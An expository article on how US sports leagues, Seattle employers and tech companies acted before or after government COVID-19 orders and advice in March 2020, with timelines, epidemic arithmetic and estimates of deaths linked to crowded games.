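# Private organizations acting ahead of governments in March 2020

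## Orders, advice and private decisions in early 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States, sports leagues, employers, universities and many individuals changed their behavior before any government required it. Doctors had no vaccine or proven drug, so slowing the disease meant keeping people apart. Governments could order distancing, recommend it or do neither, and over about four weeks most American governments went from doing neither to ordering it. Private decisions came at different points in those weeks, so how far ahead each one was depends on its date and the authority used for comparison.

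### Orders, advice and declarations

A binding order is a government rule that people or organizations must obey, such as a ban on gatherings. According to a Washington State Legislature bill report, anyone in the state who willfully violates an order under the governor's emergency powers commits a gross misdemeanor. Enforcement varied a good deal by jurisdiction, and a weakly enforced order was still binding but gave people less reason to obey. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Modeling Reveals the Impact of Stay-at-Home Orders on Human Mobility*, counted fifteen jurisdictions that threatened fines and possible jail for breaking that spring's stay-at-home orders, fourteen that would begin with a warning, and fourteen that relied on education or did not specify any enforcement.

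Official advice is a recommendation or request from a public body, with no penalty for ignoring it. The best-known American example is the White House's "15 Days to Slow the Spread" guidelines of March 16, which drew national attention but were not legally binding.

An emergency declaration frees funds and powers for a government but by itself restricts almost no one, though later accounts sometimes treat declarations as if they had closed things. Washington Governor Jay Inslee signed one on February 29, when the country had 66 confirmed cases. Local officials announced that day what they then believed to be the first American death from COVID-19. The Washington Governor's Office's *Proclamation by the Governor 20-05* (2020) directed state agencies to help affected communities and called up as much of the National Guard as the response might need. No clause applied to a private person or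 business. In the accompanying press release, *Inslee issues COVID-19 emergency proclamation*, the governor asked residents to wash their hands, clean surfaces and stay home when sick. A Seattle company that closed its offices that weekend would have gone well beyond anything the state had ordered or advised.

### The calendar

Washington was the first state to declare an emergency. The federal health secretary had declared a public health emergency a month earlier, on January 31. In *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, a study of phone-location records, the University of Notre Dame economists Cronin and Evans (2020) collected the dates for the other states. Forty-six declared emergencies between March 5 and March 13, and West Virginia was last, on March 16. Forty-five states declared an emergency before their first recorded death, by an average of nine and a half days.

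Binding limits on crowds began locally. On March 9 Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose and much of Silicon Valley, banned gatherings of 1,000 or more people, effective March 11. On March 11 San Francisco limited gatherings to fewer than 1,000 people, and Washington state limited them to fewer than 250 in the three counties around Seattle. New York State set a limit of 500 on March 12. *Timing of Community Mitigation and Changes in Reported COVID-19 and Community Mobility* (Lasry, Kidder and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, is the source for the San Francisco, Washington and New York dates.

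Two announcements that week drew far more attention than the county bans but required much less. On March 11 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic, but said the word "doesn't change what countries should do," according to *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic* (2020), a notice from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. On March 13 President Trump declared a national emergency. Its main policy effect, according to *The safest time to fly*, a study of Fox News and the pandemic response, was to make it easier for the Federal Emergency Management Agency to send money to the states.

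Closures then spread quickly. Cronin and Evans count a county's schools as closed once one public school there has closed. By this generous measure, closures reached 10% of the population on March 12, half on March 15 and 99% by March 22. By March 23, more than 90% of Americans lived in states that had banned restaurant dining and large gatherings and closed entertainment venues.

Stay-at-home orders, which some governments called shelter-in-place orders, came last. They required people to remain at home except for listed purposes such as buying food or seeking medical care. Cronin and Evans found that no state or county had one on March 15. Nine days later such orders covered half the population, and by March 29 they covered 80%. About 4% of Americans never came under one. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020), a second CDC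 report, also covers the territories. It dates the first territorial order to March 15, in Puerto Rico, and the first state order to March 19, in California. Of the 56 states and territories in the report, including the District of Columbia, 42 issued mandatory orders, eight only advised people to stay home and six did neither.

In counties that had a stay-at-home order, the order came an average of 15.8 days after the emergency declaration. Many of the private decisions people remember from March 2020 were made in this interval, after governments had declared an emergency but before they had told most people to do anything about it.

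### Why days mattered

A fortnight is a short time for a legislature or a board of directors. It is a long time in an epidemic. Suppose infections double every three days. After $d$ days they have grown by a factor of $2^{d/3}$, so a week's delay multiplies them by

$$2^{7/3} \approx 5.0$$

and a single day's delay adds about 26%.

Three days is a reasonable round figure for the epidemic's doubling time in the United States that March. Gao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Mobile Phone Location Data Indications of Travel and Stay-at-Home Mandates*, fitted growth curves to each state's confirmed cases before its stay-at-home order and found a median doubling time of 2.6 days. In the raw case counts, the typical doubling time was 1.8 days in New York and 4.5 in Washington. At those rates, a week's delay would multiply cases by roughly fifteen in New York and three in Washington.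 Laboratories were also expanding their testing, so some of the growth in confirmed cases came from finding infections that already existed, and true infections probably doubled somewhat more slowly.

The factor of five also assumes that nothing slows the epidemic during the week of waiting. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a modeling study of England, puts first-wave deaths at 48,600. It estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced them to 25,600 (with a range of 15,900 to 38,400), while a lockdown one week later would have raised them to 132,800. These are factors of about two and three. One likely reason they are smaller than five is that many people in England had already reduced their contacts before the lockdown began.

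The calculation that closing a week early cuts an epidemic to a fifth assumes that a whole population acts together. A single employer or league affects only the infections that would have passed through its own offices or arenas, unless others copy it.

### Three senses of "ahead of government"

When people say that an organization acted ahead of government, they may mean that it took a step before a binding order required it, before official advice recommended it, or after officials had said it was unnecessary or unwise.

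One document from the period is enough to separate the three. On March 9, in Santa Clara County Public Health Department's *Order Requiring Cancelation of Mass Gatherings of More than 1,000 Persons* (2020), health officials combined a ban, a long list of recommendations and an explicit decision to leave schools open. Consider what three local organizations might have done that week:

- A theater with 2,000 seats cancels its show on March 11. It is not ahead of anyone, because the ban is in force.
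- A software company sends its office staff home on March 10. No binding order requires this, and none will until the following week. But the county has just urged employers to suspend nonessential travel, cancel large in-person meetings and consider telecommuting for appropriate employees. The company is ahead of a binding order and roughly in line with official advice.
- A school with no confirmed case closes on March 10. The county has said that it is not recommending closures, on the ground that the evidence had not shown children to be at high risk of serious illness, and that they should carry on with their education as far as possible. The school is acting against the county's stated position.

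The most common way for a private organization to get ahead of government is to act before a binding order. This is also the weakest evidence of foresight, since the organization may only have done what health officials asked. An organization that acts before official advice has relied on its own or someone else's assessment of the danger. One that defies an official position has also relied on such an assessment, and will have the most to explain if the danger turns out to be small.

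Private organizations could also lag behind governments. On March 5 Santa Clara County recommended against large gatherings. The San Jose Sharks, a professional ice hockey team, played at home that night, and the next day their parent company, Sharks Sports & Entertainment, announced that the weekend's events at its arena would go on as scheduled. It encouraged future guests to follow the health department's suggestion that people at higher risk avoid such events, which left the decision to spectators. The team played three home games in all after the recommendation, according to *Sharks President Defends Playing Games Amid COVID-19 Concerns* (Schuster, 2020). When the county issued a ban on March 9, the arena's management said the same day that it would "adhere to the mandated guideline" and review the three home games left in March, according to TSN's *Sharks to adhere to county ban, review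 home dates* (2020).

### Which government?

American states have their own authority over public health, and counties and cities often act before their state does. Lasry and colleagues compiled the dates of government measures in four metropolitan areas, and the order in which state and local governments acted differs in each.

| Area | State emergency declaration | First local emergency declaration | First binding limit on gatherings | First local stay-at-home order | State stay-at-home order |
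|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | February 29 | March 2 (King County) | March 11 (state and county) | March 24 (Snohomish County) | March 23 |
| San Francisco | March 4 | February 25 (San Francisco) | March 11 (state and San Francisco) | March 16 (five counties) | March 19 |
| New York City | March 7 | March 12 | March 12 (state) | March 20 | March 20 |
| New Orleans | March 11 | March 11 (Orleans Parish) | March 13 (state) | March 20 (Orleans Parish) | March 22 |

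San Francisco declared an emergency eight days before California and 17 days before the president, while New York City declared one five days after New York State. These differences in timing mattered most for stay-at-home orders in the Bay Area. Seven jurisdictions there, including Santa Clara County, ordered residents home on March 16, when they had 258 confirmed cases and four deaths. San Mateo County (2020) described those cases as more than half of California's total. The state issued its own order three days later, and the federal government never issued one. A San Francisco office that sent its staff home on March 17 therefore acted two days before the governor but a day after the county.

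Counties acted before their states often enough to distort any national tally. Cronin and Evans found 294 counties that issued stay-at-home orders before their states did, and 485 that closed schools first. Each group was a small minority of counties, but it included many of the largest and held roughly 30% of the American population. A claim that an organization was "ahead of government" therefore needs to specify which government and give a date.

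On March 12, an editorial in the conservative Washington Times (2020) criticized the federal government's "lethargic response" and noted that Switzerland had already banned gatherings of more than 1,000 people. It said the private sector had now stepped up, with the National Basketball Association (NBA) suspending its season and music venues and theaters closing, all "absent a government order." This was true of the federal government, which had not ordered any limits on gatherings. The claim is less certain for state and local governments. Santa Clara County already had limits on crowds in force, limits had been announced for San Francisco and the Seattle area, and New York State issued its own that same day. The editorial did not name the theaters, and some of the organizations it praised may have been following state or local orders.

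Writers on the risks of advanced AI took up the episode within months because it looked like a rehearsal for a gradual, or slow, takeoff, in which very powerful AI develops over years and gives visible warnings. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), used the researcher Paul Christiano's economic version of the idea, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The hope is that a slow takeoff lets people learn from smaller failures, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these chances and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them. The post's examples are mostly of governments, but leagues, employers and universities had much the same warnings.

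## The NBA suspends its season

At 9:32 p.m. Eastern time on March 11, 2020, the NBA, North America's leading professional basketball league, announced that it was suspending its season because a player had tested positive for the coronavirus. No government had ordered the league to stop, and the suspension is probably the best-known private decision of that month. The NBA had learned of the danger early, but it did almost nothing about its crowds for six weeks, then suspended play less than two hours after the positive test. Even so, people often cite the suspension as proof that private organizations saw the danger first.

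### Six weeks of warning

The NBA heard about the virus sooner than most American employers because it did business in China. *'He's got it'*, an oral history for the broadcaster ESPN (Holmes and MacMahon, 2025), reports that Adam Silver, the league's commissioner, first learned of it from colleagues there, some weeks before the end of January. The league closed its Chinese offices on January 23, the same day China locked down Wuhan, where the outbreak had begun. Silver gives the same closing date in *When the clock stopped*, a similar history for The New York Times (Blinder and Drape, 2021), and says the offices were in Shanghai and Beijing.

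On January 29 Silver met David Ho at a Brooklyn Nets game. Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, had advised the NBA in the early 1990s, when the player Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV, and the Chinese and Hong Kong governments during the SARS outbreak. When Silver asked what was going to happen, Ho pointed out that the restaurants in New York's Chinatown were empty. The people with the best information about China were already staying away, and the rest of the city had not noticed. The next day, the WHO declared an international emergency, and Silver asked Ho to become the league's consultant.

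The league then sent its teams a series of memos. The first, on January 31, listed six known American cases, included a link to the CDC and recommended washing hands and not sharing water bottles. After further memos on February 24, 27 and 29, the league was telling teams to consult local infectious disease specialists, prepare temperature checks and arrange access to testing. Washington's governor declared an emergency on February 29 but asked much less of residents. In a memo in early March, the league suggested fist bumps instead of high-fives, and in another on March 6 it told teams to prepare for the possibility of playing without fans.

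Until March 6 the memos dealt mainly with players and staff. Arenas stayed open to full crowds, although Silver had been worried about filling them with nearly 20,000 people even before his conversation with Ho, according to Holmes and MacMahon. By early February, they report, he was buying extra toilet paper for the family home.

### March 11

Local governments had begun to act by then. Mission Local (2020), a San Francisco news site, reported that the city had recommended canceling nonessential gatherings, including sporting events, on March 6, and that the Golden State Warriors, the city's NBA team, had rebuffed the recommendation. At about noon Eastern time on March 11, the Warriors' president, Rick Welts, met Mayor London Breed and asked to play the next night's game as planned. Breed refused to allow a crowd. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Order of the Health Officer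 C19-05* (2020) prohibited indoor gatherings of 1,000 or more people from 1 p.m. local time that day through March 25. The Warriors agreed to play in an empty arena.

At 1 p.m. in New York, Silver met Michele Roberts, who led the players' union. In the full text of the ESPN history, carried by the sports site BarDown, Roberts says she arrived ready to demand that games stop if any player tested positive, and to recommend that players refuse to play if Silver resisted. She recalls that Silver agreed at once. Silver does not recall such a specific conversation and denies that the league had a preset plan to close after one positive test. He remembers suggesting a two-week pause, partly because the orders under discussion around the country could have left the league with a "hodgepodge of ordinances."

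Silver polled the owners of all 30 teams on a call at 4:30 p.m. They again discussed the pause but made no decision. According to an Associated Press report that evening, which MPR News ran as *NBA suspends season amid coronavirus; NHL 'evaluating options'*, a majority of the owners favored playing without fans.

A COVID-19 test of Rudy Gobert, a Utah Jazz player, ended the discussion. On March 9 Gobert had jokingly touched reporters' microphones after an interview, and a day later he fell ill as the team traveled to Oklahoma City. COVID-19 tests were so scarce in Oklahoma that the Jazz tried to rule out other illnesses first. Tests for influenza and strep throat came back negative around midnight, as did a panel for 20 respiratory viruses by 10 the next morning. The Jazz passed these results to the league office. The state Board of Health decided that Gobert should have a COVID-19 test,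 and a doctor took him to a hospital for it at about 2 p.m.

The arena opened at 6:30 p.m., while the test result was still pending and Gobert was at the hotel. The league and both teams knew by then that a player might be infected, and they let in a sellout crowd of 18,203.

The result arrived at about 7:50. Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, was at the arena to meet business executives and took a call from the state's health director. The Jazz heard from the doctor about three minutes later. At 7:55 Clay Bennett, who owned the home team, the Oklahoma City Thunder, phoned Silver to ask what to do. Silver asked whether Bennett had spoken to public health officials. According to BarDown, Bennett answered that the governor, to whom those officials reported, was in the room and wanted to know the league's decision. Silver told Bennett to call off the game. In Axios' *NBA commissioner Adam Silver's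 11th-hour choice on COVID suspension* (2021), Silver recalled first asking the city's health authorities, "have we been ordered to shut down?" They replied that no order had come yet.

At 8:10, just before the game was to begin, a Thunder official ran onto the court. At 8:37 the announcer told the crowd that the game was off, and staff emptied the building in under 20 minutes. The league announced 55 minutes later that it was suspending play "until further notice," starting after that night's games. Silver had the authority to act without a board meeting and had not called one.

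The league let the games in progress finish. It initially planned to play the last game of the night, in Sacramento, but one of the referees had worked a Jazz game earlier that week. In Blinder and Drape's history, Silver remembers cancelling that game before announcing the suspension. The ESPN timeline puts the cancellation about an hour after the announcement, when some of the players had already made clear that they did not want to play.

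### How far ahead the league was

The NBA suspended its season before any government had forbidden it to play, but it was not the first to act on crowds. San Francisco had already banned them. *NBA Suspends Season; Oregon State Championships, NCAA Tourney To Limit Fans* (Parks, 2020) reported that, on the day of the suspension, Oregon's governor banned gatherings of more than 250 people for four weeks. The Portland Trail Blazers were due to play at home the next night. New York State set its own limit on March 12, so within a day of the suspension, binding orders had ruled out normal crowds for at least four teams: the Warriors, the Trail Blazers, the New York Knicks and the Brooklyn Nets.

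The NBA was also behind official advice for most of March 11. That morning a congressman asked Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, whether the NBA was underreacting or the Ivy League, which had just cancelled its basketball tournaments, was overreacting. Fauci recommended against large crowds, and added that if this meant NBA games without an audience, "so be it." Games went ahead that evening in Philadelphia, Miami, Atlanta and Dallas. When the league acted, it went further than Fauci had advised and suspended play instead of holding games without spectators.

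The league's policy conflicted most directly with local advice in Washington, D.C. DC Health (2020), the city's health department, recommended on March 11 that organizers postpone or cancel nonessential gatherings of 1,000 or more people. Monumental Sports & Entertainment (2020), which owns the city's Wizards basketball team and Capitals ice hockey team, responded that its games would stay open to spectators "at the current direction of the NBA and NHL." Beck (2020), in *The NBA Made the Only Move It Could*, wrote that the Wizards had "defied local government pleas."

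That is a little hard on the team. The mayor had said she was not herself recommending the cancellation of major sporting events, according to the local television station WUSA9. The company's owner, Ted Leonsis, wrote on March 12 that it had asked both leagues for permission to play without fans, in a statement quoted by the hockey site Russian Machine Never Breaks (2020). By then the season had stopped, so this was an easy claim to make. But the company had attributed the policy to the leagues a day earlier, before it had any reason to shift the blame. If Leonsis was right, the central control that let Silver stop all 30 teams in one evening had also held back a team that wanted to follow its health department.

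After Gobert's test, the NBA probably could not have kept to a normal schedule, whatever anyone believed about the wider epidemic. Beck pointed out that one infected player meant quarantining his team, then its latest opponent, then that opponent's other recent opponents. In a league of 30 teams, this would soon reach almost everyone. The league also relied on the state for the test. Oklahoma's health board approved it, a state laboratory processed it, and state officials supplied the kits for the other 58 members of the Jazz's traveling party. If the board had refused, the NBA would most likely have played for a few more days in empty arenas or begun the two-week pause that Silver had suggested. A second Jazz player, Donovan Mitchell, tested positive the next morning, so the league might not have had to wait long for another case.

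Ho told Holmes and MacMahon that the NBA was "much more proactive than the rest of society" in preparing. That is a fair description of the memos, although Ho was the league's own adviser. The better argument that the league led others is that people noticed the suspension. Fauci later described it as a sign that "something really, really serious is going on," and Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general who had also advised the league, called it a powerful signal. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of two other events that evening. President Trump addressed the nation at 9:01, the actor Tom Hanks disclosed a positive test at 9:14, and the NBA announced the suspension at 9:32. Phone-location records show that Americans' movements changed at about this date, which any of the three events could explain.

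### The other leagues on March 12

The effect on other sports is easier to trace, because several of their officials gave reasons for their decisions. The National Hockey League (NHL) had been following local mandates while trying to avoid "premature or unnecessary measures," its commissioner said in the NHL's *National Hockey League Pauses 2019-20 Season* (2020), issued on March 12. He gave Gobert's positive test as the reason for pausing the season. The two leagues shared many buildings and locker rooms, and it now seemed likely that someone in hockey would test positive too. Gobert's result was therefore evidence about the NHL's own exposure, so the league was doing more than imitating the NBA.

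Major League Soccer had already stopped by then, the second big North American league to do so, according to theScore's *MLS suspends season for 30 days due to COVID-19*. Its commissioner cited guidance from the CDC and the agency's Canadian counterpart in the league's *MLS suspends 2020 season for 30 days due to COVID-19* (2020). The league had earlier postponed single matches in Seattle and San Jose, two of the places with the earliest local restrictions.

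Major League Baseball was still playing preseason games that Thursday. It delayed opening day by at least two weeks after Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, strongly recommended limits on mass gatherings, as Blum (2020) reported for the Associated Press in *MLB delays opening day by at least 2 weeks because of virus*. Half of baseball's teams train in Florida, so official advice probably mattered at least as much here as the NBA's example. MLB's *Major League Baseball to delay 2020 Opening Day* (2020) attributed the decision to "the national emergency created by the coronavirus pandemic," although President Trump did not declare one until the next day. Blum noted that the standard player's contract has a clause on national emergencies, which the league could cite to try to reduce salaries if the season lost games.

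On March 11, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sports, planned to hold its national basketball tournaments with only essential staff and some family members present. It cancelled them the next day. NCAA (2020) gave three reasons: the threat to public health, its inability to ensure that the events would not spread the disease, and the difficulty of hosting them "given ongoing decisions by other entities." GoLocalPDX's *NCAA Tournament Canceled Due to Coronavirus* (2020) reports that fourteen men's conference tournaments had already been called off. Donald Remy, the NCAA's chief operating officer, told Blinder and Drape that by 4 p.m. there was "so much momentum" that the board's vote was unanimous.

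Boxing promoters watched what the NBA did because they used arenas of about the same size and had the same broadcasters. Todd duBoef, whose company had fights planned in New York for March 14 and 17, told Blinder and Drape that the NBA's decision was "the big shoe that drops for everybody." On Thursday, March 12, his company planned to go ahead without fans, but it had cancelled by that night. England's Premier League stopped on March 13.

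The National Collegiate Wrestling Association did not follow the NBA's example and continued a tournament it had begun in Allen, Texas, on March 12. Its director, Jim Giunta, told Blinder and Drape that the wrestlers had already exposed one another to the virus, and that stopping the tournament would have sent 600 coaches and parents into the town.

The Ivy League, a conference of eight universities, had acted before any of them. On March 10 its presidents cancelled the men's and women's basketball tournaments scheduled for that weekend and severely limited spectators at other events, according to Princeton University Athletics' *Ivy League Cancels Basketball Tournaments, Limits Spectators In All Sporting Events* (2020). On March 11 they cancelled all spring sports, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported. The conference's director said that public health authorities and medical professionals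 had convinced them, and they did not cite a positive test among the players. The Ivy League had much less at stake than the NBA, and its regular-season champions still qualified for the national tournaments. But it acted on the same kind of advice that was available to the NBA before an infection forced it to.

### The cost of stopping and the cost of playing on

Silver told Axios he estimated that the suspension affected the livelihoods of 55,000 people. The loss in ticket and concession sales can be estimated at roughly $300 million. The leading teams had played 65 and 63 of their 82 games, which suggests that about 270 games remained across the league, and an average game brought in about $1.2 million at the gate. The owners were already leaning toward playing in empty arenas, which would have meant giving up that money for a time. Stopping altogether also put broadcasting and sponsorship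 income at risk.

On the night of March 11, the league was thinking of a suspension of about two weeks. Silver spoke on television the next evening of "at least 30 days," according to The Ringer (2020). The season resumed four months later at Walt Disney World in Florida, without ordinary crowds. Silver's decision on March 11 was to accept a short closure, so it is little evidence of whether the league would have chosen a four-month one.

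The cost of having played until then fell mostly on other people. The figure for gate revenue comes from Ahammer, Halla and Lackner (2023), in *Mass gatherings contributed to early COVID-19 mortality*, three economists who tried to measure that cost. American arenas hosted 78 NBA games and 57 NHL games between March 1 and March 11, with an average audience of about 18,000. The leagues had set their schedules long before the pandemic, so whether a city happened to have two home games in those days or five should have had nothing to do with how much virus was there. The economists used this accident of scheduling as a natural experiment. They took the 38 counties with an arena and the 204 counties next to them, and estimated

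$$\text{deaths}_c = \beta \cdot \text{games}_c + X_c\delta + \gamma_s + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $\text{deaths}_c$ is the number of COVID-19 deaths per million residents of county $c$ by April 30, and $\text{games}_c$ is the number of games played in that county or a neighboring one. $X_c$ is the county's other characteristics, such as population density, age, income and hospitals. $\gamma_s$ is a separate constant for each state, so the comparison is between counties in the same state, and $\varepsilon_c$ is whatever remains unexplained. $\beta$ is the number of extra deaths per million from one more game.

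They estimated $\beta$ at 15.2, or 10.3% of the average county's death rate. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 4 to 26. The estimated effect on deaths began to rise around March 19 and kept growing, which is roughly consistent with the delay between infection and death. When the economists assigned the schedules to similar counties without teams, the effect disappeared. A team's away games had no significant effect either, which suggests that the effect came from the crowd in the building rather than from fans watching elsewhere.

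The estimate has several weaknesses. Ahammer and colleagues had no attendance figures and could show only that ticket sales had not systematically changed before the leagues stopped. Excluding the counties in New York State halves the effect, to 7.6 deaths per million, and leaves it only weakly significant. The effect is close to zero in less densely populated counties. The number of games also depends on location as well as the schedule. Counties near several arenas get more games, and they lie in large metropolitan areas, which may have had more infections for other reasons. The controls for density and airports should remove some of this problem, and the economists found no correlation between games and the county characteristics they could observe. But the controls may not remove all of it in New York, where the epidemic was worst and there are many teams.

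Each game counted toward about six of the counties in the study, which had an average of 600,000 residents, so 15 deaths per million comes to between 50 and 60 deaths per game. Other estimates vary widely. Carlin, Minard and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of large gatherings on the COVID-19 epidemic*, used a similar method and arrived at 658. An earlier version by three of the same four authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Covid cost of professional sports events* (2020), gave 52. At 658 deaths per game, the 135 games would have caused almost 89,000 deaths, about as many as the whole country had recorded by mid-May, so the lower figures are much more plausible.

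If the NBA had barred fans from games starting on March 7, the day after it told teams to prepare for that possibility, some 630,000 spectators would have been kept out of around 35 games, at about seven games a day. At 50 to 60 deaths per game, this would have prevented about 2,000 deaths by the end of April, or about 1,000 on the estimate that leaves out New York. The teams would have lost about $42 million in ticket sales. Even if the ban had prevented only 200 deaths, the loss would have been $210,000 for each life saved. The owners would have borne all of it, and most of the people saved would never have bought a ticket.

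## Seattle's large employers send staff home

On March 4, 2020, Microsoft and Amazon, which together employed about 100,000 people in the Seattle area, told most of their office staff there to work from home. No binding order required this until Washington's stay-at-home order 19 days later, but officials had already recommended it. That afternoon, King County, which contains Seattle and Microsoft's campus in Redmond, had asked employers to let as many people as possible work remotely, and Microsoft had known the request was coming.

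### A dinner on February 25

Trevor Bedford, a computational biologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, had been tracking the virus since early January. On the morning of February 25 he presented his projections for the city to the center's leaders. Washington then had one known case, a man who fell ill after a trip to Wuhan and had since recovered. According to *Saving a city* (Fry, 2020), an account in Fortune magazine, the center's new director, Thomas Lynch, was so alarmed that he dropped the agenda for the next day's board breakfast to talk about the virus.

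That evening Challenge Seattle held a dinner. Its members are 19 of the area's largest employers and institutions, including Amazon, Microsoft, Boeing, Costco and Starbucks, and it normally works on education, housing and transportation. Its head, the former governor Christine Gregoire, went over Bedford's projections. Susan Mullaney, who ran the health care group Kaiser Permanente in Washington, presented its own models' results. The guests compared the danger with the 1918 influenza, and some were struck by an assessment that the CDC was six to eight weeks behind. Gregoire recalled "absolute shock around the table." The head of the insurer Symetra texted senior colleagues that night that this was a crisis.

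The guests gave these accounts in the weeks after the outbreak, when everyone knew that Bedford had been right to worry, but their actions at the time were less dramatic. Amazon asked its staff that week to put off nonessential travel, but the large employers did not start sending people home until the following week. Even Fred Hutch, where Bedford worked, did not make remote work mandatory until March 4, eight days after his presentation. At Washington's doubling time of 4.5 days, infections would grow about 3.4-fold in that time.

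Microsoft had an even earlier warning from its own staff. In January, when the world had fewer than 2,000 known cases, the head of one of its research labs told his team that the numbers were on "a very scary exponential curve" and could reach 70,000 in late February and potentially millions after that, according to Microsoft's *Quiet collective*. His forecast was good, as the worldwide total was nearly 90,000 by the beginning of March, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Yet until February 29 Microsoft's leaders saw the virus largely as a problem for their suppliers in China, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald.

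### The weekend of the first death

On February 28 health authorities announced the state's second case, a teenager who had not traveled. Researchers at the Seattle Flu Study, including Bedford, had found the case by testing their samples for the coronavirus in violation of state and federal guidelines. The next morning officials announced the death, and then the outbreak at a nursing home in Kirkland, less than ten miles from Microsoft's headquarters. Bedford shared a genetic analysis suggesting that the virus had been spreading unnoticed for weeks and had probably infected hundreds of people. *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*, a later study of respiratory viruses in Seattle, supports the first of these conclusions. It reports that at least one lineage had been circulating there for three to six weeks by February 28.

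Microsoft's senior executives were on a call by 4 p.m. that Saturday. Brad Smith, the company's president, worried that smart people without expertise would make poor decisions, and said that none of them had a Ph.D. in public health. Colleen Daly, a benefits manager, answered that she did. Daly learned from contacts at the county health department that the outbreak was centered on the nursing home, which helped her "bring down the alarm a little bit." The executives decided to follow public health guidance. That night they told employees to stay home if they were sick and said that health officials had no indications of wide community transmission.

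Microsoft's rule of relying on officials was sensible for a software company, but it meant adopting their mistakes too. The rule led to the wrong decision on its first night. Bedford's analysis from the same day pointed to hundreds of undetected infections.

On Sunday, March 1, Gregoire held an emergency call for Challenge Seattle's members and King County officials. The members, even fierce competitors, agreed to respond in the same way where possible on matters such as remote work and the treatment of essential staff. They promised to share their plans in advance and received notice of new state and local policies before the public did. Smith and Amazon's general counsel exchanged unreleased announcements. The calls became daily and sometimes drew 200 participants.

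The agreement removed one reason to wait. A company that sends its staff home before its rivals do may look alarmist and fall behind them. Both risks are small if the companies act on the same day. Such an agreement can also delay a member that wants to act sooner, as the NBA's central control seems to have done with the Wizards, but neither Fry nor the NZ Herald article describes such a case in Seattle.

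### Who moved first

By Wednesday, March 4, King County had 31 confirmed cases and nine deaths. Even allowing for the nursing home, so many deaths among so few cases meant there were almost certainly many undetected infections. That afternoon the county health department, Public Health – Seattle & King County, published *New Public Health Recommendations to Slow the Spread of Coronavirus* (2020). The department was "recommending, but not requiring" that employers have as many employees as possible telecommute, and that people over 60 or with certain health conditions stay away from large groups. Schools were to stay open. Dow Constantine, the elected county executive, called on employers to encourage their staff to telecommute.

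GeekWire kept a running log of the region's response. The log shows when the site posted each item, so a company may have made its decision somewhat earlier.

| Time of post | Organization | Step |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 10:11 a.m. | Google | Gives staff in Washington state the option of remote work |
| March 4, 2:31 p.m. | King County health officials | Advise people to work from home and postpone gatherings |
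| March 4, 4:20 p.m. | Boeing | Enables telecommuting "when possible" |
| March 4, 4:23 p.m. | Nordstrom | Encourages remote work |
| March 4, 4:56 p.m. | Microsoft | Recommends remote work until March 25 |
| March 4, 5:05 p.m. | Fred Hutch | Makes remote work mandatory, except for essential staff |
| March 4, 11:09 p.m. | Amazon | Tells staff to work from home until March 31 |
| March 5, 8:00 a.m. | Google | Asks everyone who can work remotely to do so |
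| March 5, 10:11 p.m. | Boeing | Asks staff who can work offsite to telecommute |

Google acted first, but it only gave employees the option of working from home. Amazon had a similar policy earlier in the week that let employees make arrangements with their managers, according to WKBW's *Amazon, Facebook encouraging Seattle-based employees to work from home amid COVID-19 outbreak*. After the county issued its advice, companies that had been allowing remote work began to recommend it.

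The companies were open about following county guidance. In its memo to staff, Microsoft called the new policy "consistent with King County guidance" and linked to the county's recommendations. Amazon based its email on the same guidance, GeekWire reported that night. Microsoft's March 4 memo only recommended remote work, and told people whose jobs had to be done on site to keep coming in. The company began to insist on remote work the next day, according to the Times article. Some later accounts make the decision sound stricter than it was. *Quiet collective*, for example, describes a decision "to require" remote work.

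In its memo, Microsoft went further than King County by making the same recommendation to staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, a day before Santa Clara County recommended against large gatherings.

The few hours between the county's advice and the companies' emails are weak evidence about who persuaded whom, because the two sides were to some extent planning together. County officials had been on Gregoire's first calls, and Smith told the Times that Microsoft had advance notice of the recommendations. The county also needed the companies to take its advice. Cassidy (2020), in the Seattle Met magazine piece *The Future of Work*, observed that the health authority had already urged remote work, but two of the largest technology companies were now "actually listening." The head of the Downtown Seattle Association said their decision "clearly signaled to others to take similar steps."

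Twitter, in San Francisco, is a better example of a company that acted before official advice. According to its own blog posts (Twitter, 2020), it suspended noncritical travel and events on February 29 and began "strongly encouraging" all employees worldwide to work from home on March 2. It made remote work mandatory immediately in Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, partly because of government restrictions, and for all employees on March 11. The March 2 policy came two days before King County's advice and four days before San Francisco recommended canceling nonessential gatherings. Abril (2020) reported that it covered about 5,000 people and that Square, a payments company also run by Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave its 4,000 employees the same advice.

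Twitter had less to lose than most companies because it had already been moving toward a more distributed workforce, as it wrote in its March 2 post. Dorsey was already a strong supporter of remote work, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google and Twitter tell employees to work from home due to Coronavirus* (2020). Not everyone in the technology industry agreed about the danger. On March 6 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that "the coronavirus panic is dumb."

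### What it cost

Sending people home disrupted Microsoft's own work very little. More than 40,000 employees normally came to the main campus each day, and by the end of the following week fewer than 5,000 did. Executives tracked how often engineers submitted changes to the company's code as a rough measure of productivity. Submissions dipped slightly on the first day and then recovered. Moz, a smaller Seattle technology company that closed its offices on March 5, expected "no negative impact to our business operations."

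Seattle's large employers were able to send staff home partly through luck. Many Seattle companies built the online storage and computing services that make remote work possible, and Microsoft sold one of the main programs for online meetings. Downtown workers were already telecommuting more than twice as much in 2019 as in 2010.

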